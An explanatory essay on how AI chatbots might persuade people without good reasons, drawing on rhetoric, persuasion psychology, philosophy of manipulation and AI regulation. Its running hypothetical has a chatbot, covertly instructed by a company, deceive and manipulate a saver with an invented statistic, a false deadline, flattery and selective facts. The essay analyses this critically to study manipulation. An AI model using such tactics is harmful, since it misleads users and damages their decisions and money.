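# Non-Rational Persuasion by AI Systems and How to Detect It

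## Reasons, evidence and other ways to change a mind

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Lawyers, advertisers, preachers and friends do it, and now chatbots do too. People have studied it for more than two thousand years, first as rhetoric, the craft of public speaking, and since the early twentieth century also as a branch of social psychology. Scholars in both traditions had to deal with the fact that a speaker can change minds with good reasons, bad ones or hardly any at all.

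Some definitions of persuasion are broader than others. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses a definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which requires persuasion to be intentional, to succeed, and to leave the other person "some measure of freedom". This definition excludes manipulation. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) counts any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. The broader definition suits AI systems better because researchers can ask whether a chatbot's users changed their minds without first settling whether the chatbot intends anything.

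### What makes an argument good

In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements (the premises) that someone offers in support of another statement (the conclusion). It is valid if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The argument "Every fund that beat the market last year will beat it this year; this fund beat it last year; so it will beat it this year" is valid, but it gives no reason to believe its conclusion because the first premise is false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true.

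People arguing about money, health or politics usually offer evidence rather than a deductively valid proof. Evidence makes a conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. It is strong when we would expect to see it if the claim were true and would be surprised to see it otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds you should give it now.

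Suppose a fund manager has beaten the market five years in a row, and someone claims she is skilled. In this made-up example, a skilled manager beats the market in 70 percent of years and an unskilled one in 50 percent. The probability of a five-year run is then about 17 percent for a skilled manager and 3 percent for an unskilled one, a ratio of roughly 5.4. If one manager in twenty is skilled, the run raises the probability that this one is from 5 percent to about 22 percent. The run is real evidence of skill, but she has most likely just been lucky.

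An argument's quality is separate from its power to convince. Advertising a fund's success "five years running" attracts buyers, though by the calculation above it is modest evidence, and a flawless proof can fail to convince an audience. We can judge an argument's quality with logic and statistics, but we have to test it on people to find out whether it convinces them.

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind through relevant reasons that they can examine and reject. McKenna adopts a stricter definition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On their account, A rationally persuades B when A brings B to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving reasons, B adopts it because B recognises those reasons, and A intends all of this. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in the condition that B adopts the attitude because of the reasons. A message can be full of arguments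 and still persuade a reader because, for instance, its conclusion suits their politics. A message can also give reasons without stating them. In McKenna's example, people who watch a film of a factory farm with almost no narration may change their minds rationally.

Non-rational persuasion is persuasion whose effect does not depend on the quality of the reasons. It need not be morally wrong. A nurse's calm voice may get a frightened patient to accept an injection, and few people would object. Philosophers dispute when it becomes manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. The definition of non-rational persuasion suggests a way to test for it, which is to replace the good reasons in a message with bad ones, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether people are persuaded just as much.

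### Aristotle's three sources

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the oldest surviving systematic account of what moves an audience, traces persuasion by speech to three sources: the character of the speaker, the frame of mind of the audience, and "the proof, or apparent proof" in the words themselves. Textbooks still use this division and call the three sources ethos, pathos and logos.

Character here means the character that comes across in the speech, not the speaker's existing reputation. Aristotle lists good sense, good moral character and goodwill as the qualities that make us believe a speaker "apart from any proof". Trust based on these qualities can be reasonable, because an adviser without sense may be mistaken, and a clever one without goodwill may keep the best advice to himself. But a speaker only has to display these qualities to be believed, whether or not he has them.

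Aristotle is less settled about emotion. He complains that stirring a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but a chapter later he lists emotion among the legitimate means of persuasion. Scholars have argued over this for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* sets out several ways to reconcile the passages, including that he objects to emotional set pieces unrelated to the case. On his account, anger involves the belief that somebody has slighted you and had no right to. A speaker who points to a real slight is therefore talking about the facts, unlike one who makes up a slight. If that is right, an emotional appeal is not automatically non-rational, and it matters a good deal whether the fear or anger fits the facts.

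The words "apparent proof" also matter, because a fallacy that nobody notices persuades as well as a proof does. Aristotle wanted speakers to be able to argue either side of a question, partly so that they could refute people who argue unfairly. He thought the risk was tolerable because he believed that true and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", an empirical claim that nobody in fourth-century Athens could have tested.

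### Two routes to a changed mind

By the 1970s psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion but agreed on very little. Expert speakers persuaded more in some studies, made no difference in others, and in a few did worse than non-experts. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the studies had mixed two processes. In the first, the central route, a person thinks carefully about the merits of the message's claims. In the second, the peripheral route, the person relies on a surface sign, such as an attractive speaker, an expert's title or the number of arguments, without examining the arguments themselves.

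People take the central route when they have the motivation and ability to think about a message. They are more motivated when the issue affects them personally, when they are responsible for the outcome, or when they enjoy thinking. Their ability depends on background knowledge, a message they can follow and freedom from distraction. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and people rely more on surface signs as they scrutinise the message less. The theory also predicts that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-argument.

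The classic experiment comes very close to the swap test above. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 Missouri undergraduates a recorded report in favour of a compulsory final exam for seniors. Some students heard that the change might come the following year, others that it might come in ten years, after they had left. Some heard eight strong arguments, with statistics, and others heard eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the report's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers attributed the report either to a commission under a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Argument quality affected students' attitudes more when they might have to take the exam than when they would not. The source had a larger effect on students who would not have to take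 it, and the commission won significantly more agreement than the high school class only among those students.

The interactions were statistically modest (p < .02 for the arguments and p < .05 for the source), and the study covered one topic on one campus. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using a magazine advertisement with sports celebrities in place of the professor. An often overlooked side result of the campus study suggests that Aristotle's sources of persuasion are not independent. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for weak ones, a bigger gap than the stated credentials produced (6.8 against 5.7).

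The central and peripheral routes do not correspond to rational and non-rational persuasion. Petty and colleagues picked their strong arguments by a pretest, keeping those that drew mostly favourable thoughts, so "strong" meant convincing on reflection. The students sat in cubicles with headphones on and could not check any of the statistics, so invented ones would presumably have persuaded them just as well. Careful thought can also be biased, as the theory allows. Relying on surface signs is often sensible, because nobody has time to examine every message and an expert's word is usually some evidence.

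The theory has already come up in discussions of AI. David Rand, one of the researchers behind a large 2025 experiment on political persuasion by chatbots, told Temple Law School that he thinks facts and evidence are the best way to change attitudes durably when people are paying attention. When they are not, he said, "you need to resort to other methods". This is his belief about the mechanism, and it leaves open what happens when the facts are wrong.

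### How a language model comes to argue

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. The collection includes arguments for the prosecution and the defence, fund prospectuses and consumer warnings, and predicting any of them well requires anticipating the sort of argument its writer would make. Truth matters at this stage only to the extent that it improves prediction. In the second stage, people, and increasingly other models, rate or compare the network's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers use this stage to make models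 more helpful and honest, and raters can mark down falsehoods they notice, but a rater who does not check a claim rewards it for sounding right. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, but there is no such solution to whether a particular person should buy a particular fund. The resulting system can argue equally fluently for or against buying the fund, depending on its instructions.

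### Six messages to a saver

Suppose a saver has £20,000 in an insured account that pays 4 percent a year and plans to use the money as a house deposit in three years. Without telling savers, a company has instructed its chatbot to get them to move their money into a high-risk fund. This instruction is a hidden incentive, meaning a goal of the AI system that the user doesn't know about. The chatbot tries six messages.

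1. A fair comparison. Over twenty years the fund has grown by 8 percent a year on average, after charges. It lost money in five of those years, and 35 percent in the worst. The account cannot lose money, and the saver needs the money in three years.
2. True but one-sided facts. The fund gained 19 percent last year, and its manager has won two industry awards.
3. An invented statistic. According to researchers, 94 percent of savers who switched were better off within three years. No such research exists.
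4. False urgency. The fund closes to new investors at midnight. It does not.
5. Flattery. Most people could not follow these figures, but this saver obviously can.
6. Forty claims in a row, about the fund, inflation, interest rates, house prices and the history of the stock market, all in one reply.

The fair comparison counts as a reason only if its figures are right and the past twenty years are some guide to the next three. If so, the saver can work out that the account will hold about £22,500 after three years. The fund would hold about £25,200 at its average rate, but a single year like its worst would cut the original £20,000 to £13,000. Given these facts, someone saving for a pension thirty years away might well switch, while this saver might well stay put. The comparison would still be rational persuasion if the saver stayed, even though that would be a poor result for the company.

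The one-sided facts are true and relevant, but they are a reason for switching only if the omitted facts would not outweigh them, and here they would. Nearly every fund has had a good year and won an award, so a chatbot instructed to sell could have found two such facts about a bad fund almost as easily as about a good one. The likelihood ratio of the whole message is therefore close to 1. The saver, who does not know about the instructions, will probably assume the facts are a fair sample. McKenna describes the same trick in his example of a historian who claims to set out the plain facts but selects only the flattering ones. He calls this manipulative, and perhaps deceptive, even though it may look like rational persuasion.

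The invented statistic is plain deception. It would be a strong reason to switch if it were true and if the savers who switched resembled this one. A saver who weighs it carefully reasons well from a false premise, but will still be misled unless they look the figure up.

A real deadline would be a reason to decide today, but not a reason to invest, unless the chance to invest were worth more than the time to check. The false deadline takes that time away, and according to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, a person who cannot examine a case relies more on surface signs.

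The flattery would count as a reason only if the saver were a good judge of funds and the chatbot had some evidence of it. Even then, it would be a reason for the saver to trust their own judgement rather than to buy the fund. It may still work because, as Aristotle observed, people judge differently when they feel pleased and friendly.

The forty claims are the hardest to assess. Each would have to be true and relevant, and they would have to be independent of one another. If each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, forty independent claims would have a combined ratio of about 45, which is very strong evidence. If all forty restated last year's gain in different words, the combined ratio would be only 1.1. The saver can hardly tell which is the case from the screen, and may not try. Petty and colleagues pointed out that in an earlier experiment comparing two arguments with six, listeners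 who ignored the content entirely would still have noticed that one side had more arguments.

A stranger reading over the saver's shoulder would probably spot the flattery and might be suspicious of the deadline. But the invented statistic looks exactly like a real one, and the one-sided facts would pass a fact-check. Even the fair comparison could persuade for a bad reason, if the saver read it half asleep and agreed because it had numbers in it. This raises two questions about AI systems that talk to people: what would non-rational persuasion look like, and how could anyone tell that it had happened?

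## Where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A nurse's calm voice and a salesman's invented deadline can both change someone's mind without giving them a good reason, but most people object only to the deadline. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied this difference for its own sake. They discussed it in medical ethics, where a patient's consent may not count if a doctor manipulated them into giving it, and in arguments about advertising. They have now proposed several definitions of manipulation but don't agree on which is right.

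The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do something but has run out of reasons to give her. He could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, frighten her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People sometimes call each of these tactics manipulative. A good definition of manipulation should cover most of them but exclude wearing a suit to a job interview, even though the suit tells the interviewer almost nothing about how you work.

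### Five accounts of manipulation

Perhaps a manipulator gets round your reasoning instead of engaging it. If philosophers have a dominant view, according to Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, it is that a manipulator intentionally "bypasses or subverts" the other person's rational capacities. Subliminal advertising as most people imagine it would be a perfect example. The words "Drink Coke" appear on a cinema screen too briefly for you to notice, and you go and buy a Coke. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has no such power.)

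Few other influences bypass reasoning so completely. When Irving nags Tonya, she notices, thinks about it and gives in. If we loosened the definition to include any non-rational influence, it would also cover the suit and photographs of diseased lungs that give smokers no new information. A defender could reply, surely correctly, that fear and sympathy belong to good reasoning when they fit the facts, much as anger does on Aristotle's account. But we would still have to work out which emotional appeals fit the facts, and we wanted a definition that would settle that.

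Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation works against reason but need not bypass it. On his view, a manipulator interferes with your efforts to respond to the reasons you have, so that you either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes ordinary cases much better than the Coke advertisement example does. But the view is difficult to test until someone specifies which reasons matter (moral ones, selfish ones, or only the ones you know about).

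Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make yours fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, leaving him with a false belief about his wife and unwarranted jealousy.

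Honest pressure is a problem for the trickery view. A teenager can nag for a new phone without hiding or misrepresenting anything, and the parent may buy it just to stop the nagging, without any false belief or misplaced emotion. Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about whose standards determine whether a reason is bad. For Claudia Mills, and for Noggle in 1996, manipulators offer reasons they themselves regard as bad, while Jason Hanna uses an objective standard. If someone who sincerely dreads a harmless food additive frightens you about it, that is manipulation by Hanna's standard but not by Mills's.

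In a 2025 book, Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, tried to classify pressure as a form of manipulation. On his Mistake Account, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, and one such mistake is akrasia, or acting against your own better judgement. The parent who thinks "I shouldn't be doing this" at the till fits this account well. But a parent who sensibly decides that a week of quiet is worth the price of a phone doesn't seem to have made a mistake, even though the teenager nagged just as hard. Shlomo Cohen, who published a rival book the same year, also doubts the Mistake Account. According to the *Journal of Practical Ethics*' new content alert, the editors scheduled four articles by the two men for September 2026.

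In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation in terms of pressure. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will plainly be upset otherwise. The doctor has neither rationally persuaded the patient nor forced them, and they call the area in between manipulation. This account covers nagging and sulking but not Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello when he drops a handkerchief where Othello will misread it. Most philosophers who take this approach accept that, and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure. His definition covers nearly every case, but it doesn't explain why we have one word for two such different things.

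Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), writing with targeted online advertising in mind, define manipulation as "hidden influence" in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This explains why people feel played when they find out afterwards.

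The best-known counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a guilt trip described by Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels, though she can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like Mike are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, and they add that someone who sees a strategy can allow for it when deciding. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Mike needn't be hiding anything, and recognizing his strategy doesn't stop Janice from cancelling.

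Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the example of a marketing expert who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, but still starts to doubt whether to stay childless. He also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether someone is manipulating depends on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would not have been manipulating if the buyer saw through him. Susser and colleagues distinguish trying to manipulate from succeeding, which is a fair answer to this objection but doesn't help them with the case of Mike.

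Klenk himself defines manipulation by something the manipulator doesn't care about. On his account, M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

He first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he renamed it indifference, because "careless" made people imagine lazy manipulators when many plan meticulously. The manipulator is indifferent to the method he uses, not necessarily to the person's interests. A salesman who would say anything that worked can be manipulating you even if he is certain that the car is right for you.

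Parents are an awkward case for Klenk's definition of manipulation. A father who gets his two-year-old into her coat by pretending the coat is a bear doesn't care whether the game reveals any reason for wearing it. Klenk accepts that parents who do this are manipulating their children, and says that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it departs from ordinary usage, since most people who call someone manipulative mean it as a criticism.

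Cohen thinks that searching for a definition is a mistake. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a psychological weakness, being opaque and having effects that the person doesn't want. No single feature is necessary, and there is no sharp boundary between cases. Barnhill suggests a more practical approach: name the specific feature of an influence that bothers us, then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is probably the better place to start when examining a chatbot, because it is much easier to establish that the chatbot invented a deadline than that it manipulated someone.

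Chatbots raise another difficulty because several of these definitions require intention, and nobody is sure that language models have intentions. If a company instructs its chatbot to sell a fund, we can point to the company's intention. But an algorithm that tries thousands of messages and keeps those that sell best may end up with guilt trips that no human chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses, including dropping the requirement of intention, refusing to call the result manipulation, and blaming careless designers. Klenk replaces intention with function. On his account, YouTube's "watch next" system manipulates because its function is to keep people watching and its choice of video has nothing to do with revealing reasons to watch. He concedes that under this definition, too much of what generative AI does could count as manipulation.

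### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Susser and colleagues treat it as one kind of manipulation, as does *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). Suppose you want your partner to clean the house, so you falsely tell them that their mother is coming to visit. Your partner reasons well from what you said. The view that manipulation must bypass reasoning therefore excludes plain lies, which is another objection to it.

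You can also manipulate someone without deceiving them. In another of Gorin's examples, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness. He is open about wanting her to relapse and lose the job, and she has no false beliefs about him or about alcohol.

Coercion limits a person's options. A mugger leaves you with only one sensible choice, but you fully understand your situation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The distinction is less clear when the threat is small. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does as he asks, he takes away her option of refusing and keeping the friend. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver would call this coercion only if the incentive were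 so strong that nobody could expect a rational person to resist it, and the threat of losing a friend usually isn't that strong.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of a nudge, a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, intended to improve their choices without removing any. Some nudges, such as nutrition labels, only inform people. Others use biases in judgement. For example, patients seem more likely to choose an operation when it is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when the same operation is described as having a 10 percent death rate. Susser and colleagues would not call nutrition labels manipulative, but they think putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside customers' awareness and uses a bias instead of correcting it.

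Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every way of using it. Defenders of nudges point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level and a surgeon has to mention one number first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this well with the example of a packed underground train, where you can't avoid bumping into people but aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a chatbot has to put some fact first, but that doesn't entitle its owner to order the facts to increase sales.

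### Five hard cases

The table applies the accounts to cases where their verdicts differ. "Bypassing" here has its loose sense, which covers any non-rational influence. The philosophers discussed only some of these cases, and the other verdicts follow from their definitions.

| Case | Bypassing | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic but accurate smoking warning | Yes | No | No | No | If chosen only for effect |
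| Misleading selection of true facts | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Openly announced guilt trip | Yes | If the guilt is excessive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sound argument from a speaker who doesn't care whether it is sound | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Argument too long to check | If its bulk persuades | If it leaves a false impression | No | If the listener misses the effect | If chosen only for effect |

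Smoking is dangerous, so the fear that a photographic health warning causes fits the facts, and most people would not call the warning manipulation. On Klenk's account, however, that depends on how the health ministry chose the photograph. If officials tested fifty pictures and printed whichever cut sales most, and would have used an irrelevant picture if it had worked better, then they manipulated smokers, even though the picture they printed shows an excellent reason to stop. This seems a reasonable criticism of how the officials acted, but a strange way to describe the picture.

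In the misleading selection, every sentence is true and each fact is some sort of reason, so even the loose version of bypassing doesn't cover it. *A Rational Argument* claims that a campaign manager can't build an impeccable case for his candidate, even using only true and relevant facts, because he fixed the conclusion before he looked at the evidence. This is too harsh if it means that his facts are worthless. A voter who knows that he works for the candidate can discount what he says, as jurors do with a barrister, and can listen to the other side. The misleading selection depends on the listener mistaking an advocate for an adviser, as the saver does.

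Under the trickery account, whether Mike's guilt trip is manipulation depends on the standard used to judge Janice's guilt. Mike thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he is giving her an appropriate emotion, and under Noggle's 1996 version he isn't manipulating her. By an objective standard, he is manipulating her if a holiday in New York doesn't deserve that much guilt. Announcing the tactic beforehand would make it open, but it wouldn't make the guilt more appropriate and might not make it easier to resist.

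The fourth case is also Gorin's, and Klenk treats it as important. A politician gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. If she found that slurs worked better, she would use slurs. An honest colleague could give the same speech, and a voter who followed the argument would end up with the same reasons. Yet we trust the colleague more, and we are right to, because only the colleague would keep giving us sound arguments if the polling changed. The politician's fault lies in how she chooses her words, which we can't discover by reading the speech. It is hard to say what went wrong for the voters who heard this particular speech.

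An argument can also be too long to check. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss a similar case, arguments made in a foreign language or in unintelligible jargon, which they regard as "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". They are right that listeners can't reason with an argument they can't follow. But almost everyone accepts the proof of Fermat's last theorem without being able to follow it, and they haven't been manipulated. They rely on mathematicians who checked it, which is also a good reason to accept it. A long argument becomes a problem when nobody independent has checked it and people are persuaded by its length. Length can also wear people down. Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance is exhausted form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and someone who reads forty claims late at night may well agree with the last ten out of fatigue.

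### When the method harms and the result doesn't

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how they were persuaded, and on many accounts it is damage to their autonomy, their ability to run their own life by their own judgement. On this view, rational persuasion and manipulation can both cause outcome harm, but only manipulation causes process harm.

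Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. Suppose you use excellent reasons to persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal, and neither of you knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child ends up in hospital, but you haven't manipulated anyone. Now suppose the saver moves the house deposit because of a false deadline, and the fund then rises 40 percent. The saver is £8,000 richer and may be delighted, but the company still took away the time the saver would have used to think, just as it would have if the fund had crashed.

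Whether the lucky case involved any real harm depends on why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two reasons. The Kantian reason is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, which is true even if the fund rises. The welfarist reason, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that manipulation replaces the choice of someone who knows their own circumstances with the choice of an outsider who probably doesn't. The chatbot's owner, for example, doesn't know when the saver needs the money and has no reason to ask. We can therefore expect manipulation to lead to bad outcomes in general, though there can be exceptions.

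Some philosophers deny that manipulation in itself harms anyone. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that courtship would hardly survive without some manipulation. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because the manipulator violated some other right. More commonly, philosophers hold that manipulation always or usually counts against an action, but that other considerations can outweigh it. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may have acted rightly on balance, but it would have been better to find another way.

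El-Sayed and colleagues recommend concentrating on process partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. A chatbot that persuades users to count calories will help some and endanger others who are already underweight. They also think there is "widespread consensus" against the process harms of manipulation. That may be true for clear cases, but the consensus is weaker than it sounds if people can't agree which influences are manipulative, and Cohen maintains that manipulation is not even typically bad. Still, the distinction between process and outcome means that researchers can't find out whether a chatbot manipulated people by checking whether they were better off afterwards.

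### What laws and companies count as manipulation

People who write rules need a definition of manipulation before philosophers agree on one. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call an AI output manipulative if it meets three conditions. The system must produce and communicate it in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it must do so in a way likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Rationally persuasive outputs also meet the first condition, but they work by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can be applied to software. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two categories are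 hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite real health benefits and shame a client's body in the same session.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits only some manipulation by AI systems. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave room for persuasion, including emotional appeals, that is open about its aims, gives accurate information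 and lets people judge for themselves. Under the guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if its provider did not intend any manipulation.

Two other documents deal with what a model could do to large numbers of people. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a similar entry to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds that call for extra precautions. The new threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes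 settings, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so. Neither document helps much in judging one message to one saver, though they might be more useful if the same chatbot were talking to ten million savers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, along with appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, so it would allow an honest warning about smoking. It prohibits exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, and creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and give psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis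 as examples of steering. The saver's chatbot is serving the company's agenda rather than its own, so that rule doesn't quite cover it. OpenAI has to rely instead on its rules about honesty and its ban on developers using its models to manipulate people.

The invented statistic and the false deadline are clearly manipulation under most of the definitions that apply to single messages. Article 5 is the exception, because the EU's legislators were regulating outcomes as well as process. Somebody would also have to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. A court might well find the loss in the fund's worst year significant, but the fund did well in most years. A chatbot could therefore lie to savers about a fund that usually does well without breaking this ban, though it might break other laws.

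The definitions differ more on the true but one-sided facts. Both companies' documents mention selective emphasis, so they cover the message fairly plainly. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that help a model persuade, and the message arguably misrepresents the fund as a whole. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to argue that true statements amounted to a deceptive technique, then prove the impaired decision and the harm. Flattery is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the ways of building trust and rapport, which they think can support rational persuasion as much as manipulation. Telling a saver that they are clever would meet their definition only if it made the saver decide less carefully, and it would almost never be enough on its own for Article 5.

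None of these documents directly addresses a reply that makes forty claims. If all forty are true and relevant, the reply looks like what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion, only more of it. One could argue that it exploits a mental shortcut, counting arguments instead of weighing them, and that it degrades the decision by giving the saver more than anyone could check. Anthropic's rule against exploiting biases would support the same argument. But someone would have to make that argument with evidence, because no single sentence in the reply is wrong in the way a false deadline would be.

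The fair comparison counts as manipulation only on Klenk's account. Suppose the company tried all six messages on thousands of savers and found that the fair comparison led to the most sales. Its chatbot would then send that message to every saver, but only until another message led to more.

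## Techniques people use to persuade without good reasons

Salesmen and fundraisers were testing messages and keeping whichever worked long before software could do it. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, worked undercover in car sales, door-to-door selling and similar trades to learn their methods. In *Influence* (1984), he reduced these methods to six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity. The evidence is stronger for some principles than for others, though marketing books still present them all as equally well supported.

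### Whom to trust and follow

According to Cialdini, busy people rely on rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. If a restaurant is full, for example, the food is probably decent. That rule fails if the owner has filled the tables with relatives. A persuader can exploit any of the seven principles by supplying the signal without the fact it normally indicates. In the table, a salesman tries this on the saver with the house deposit.

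| Principle | Rule of thumb | Why it usually works | The signal without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Return favours | Cooperation depends on it | A "free" financial check-up, designed to make the saver feel in debt |
| Consistency | Stick to what you said | You probably had reasons, and others rely on you | "You told me you were serious about your future" |
| Social proof | Do what others do | Others may know something you don't | "Four thousand people joined this month", when forty did |
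| Liking | Agree with people you like | Friends know you and wish you well | A salesman who supports whichever football team the saver supports |
| Authority | Believe experts | They are right more often | A grand title from a weekend course |
| Scarcity | Hurry when something is running out | Good things do sell out | "Two places left" in a fund with no limit |
| Unity | Side with your own group | Its members often share your interests | "We Yorkshire people look after each other" |

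Scarcity, for example, persuades through a series of inferences. A saver who hears that a fund has two places left infers that other people have looked at it and liked it, and concludes that taking a day to think could mean missing the chance. Each step would be sensible if places really were limited. A person who ignored all queues, doctors' advice and friends' recommendations would avoid some tricks but make worse decisions overall.

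Psychologists usually report the strength of such effects in two ways. Cohen's d and the closely related Hedges' g give the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The correlation r is 0 when a technique has no effect. If about half of all the people asked say yes, an r of .15 means that the technique raised agreement by about 15 percentage points. Psychologists call that a small effect, but it might matter to a charity asking for donations.

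Social proof has the best evidence. In the 1950s Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with a group of actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of several lines matched another in length. On some rounds the actors all gave the same, obviously wrong answer, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people for *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent when they paid for correct answers. Rod Bond's 2005 meta-analysis pooled 125 experiments of this type and found an average effect of d = 0.89.

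But these experiments measure what people say in front of others. Many of Asch's participants told him afterwards that they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. When a single actor disagreed with the rest, conformity fell to between 5 and 10 percent. There is much less evidence specifically for unity, although *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian version of Asch's experiment in which 76 political science students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

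The famous experiments on authority have a similar limitation, in that they are strong evidence that people obey an official standing over them but weaker evidence that an official can make them believe something. In Stanley Milgram's first published experiment, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum, because a man in a lab coat told them to continue. Nick Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent obeyed to the end. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the experiment but stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 percent were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 40 people.

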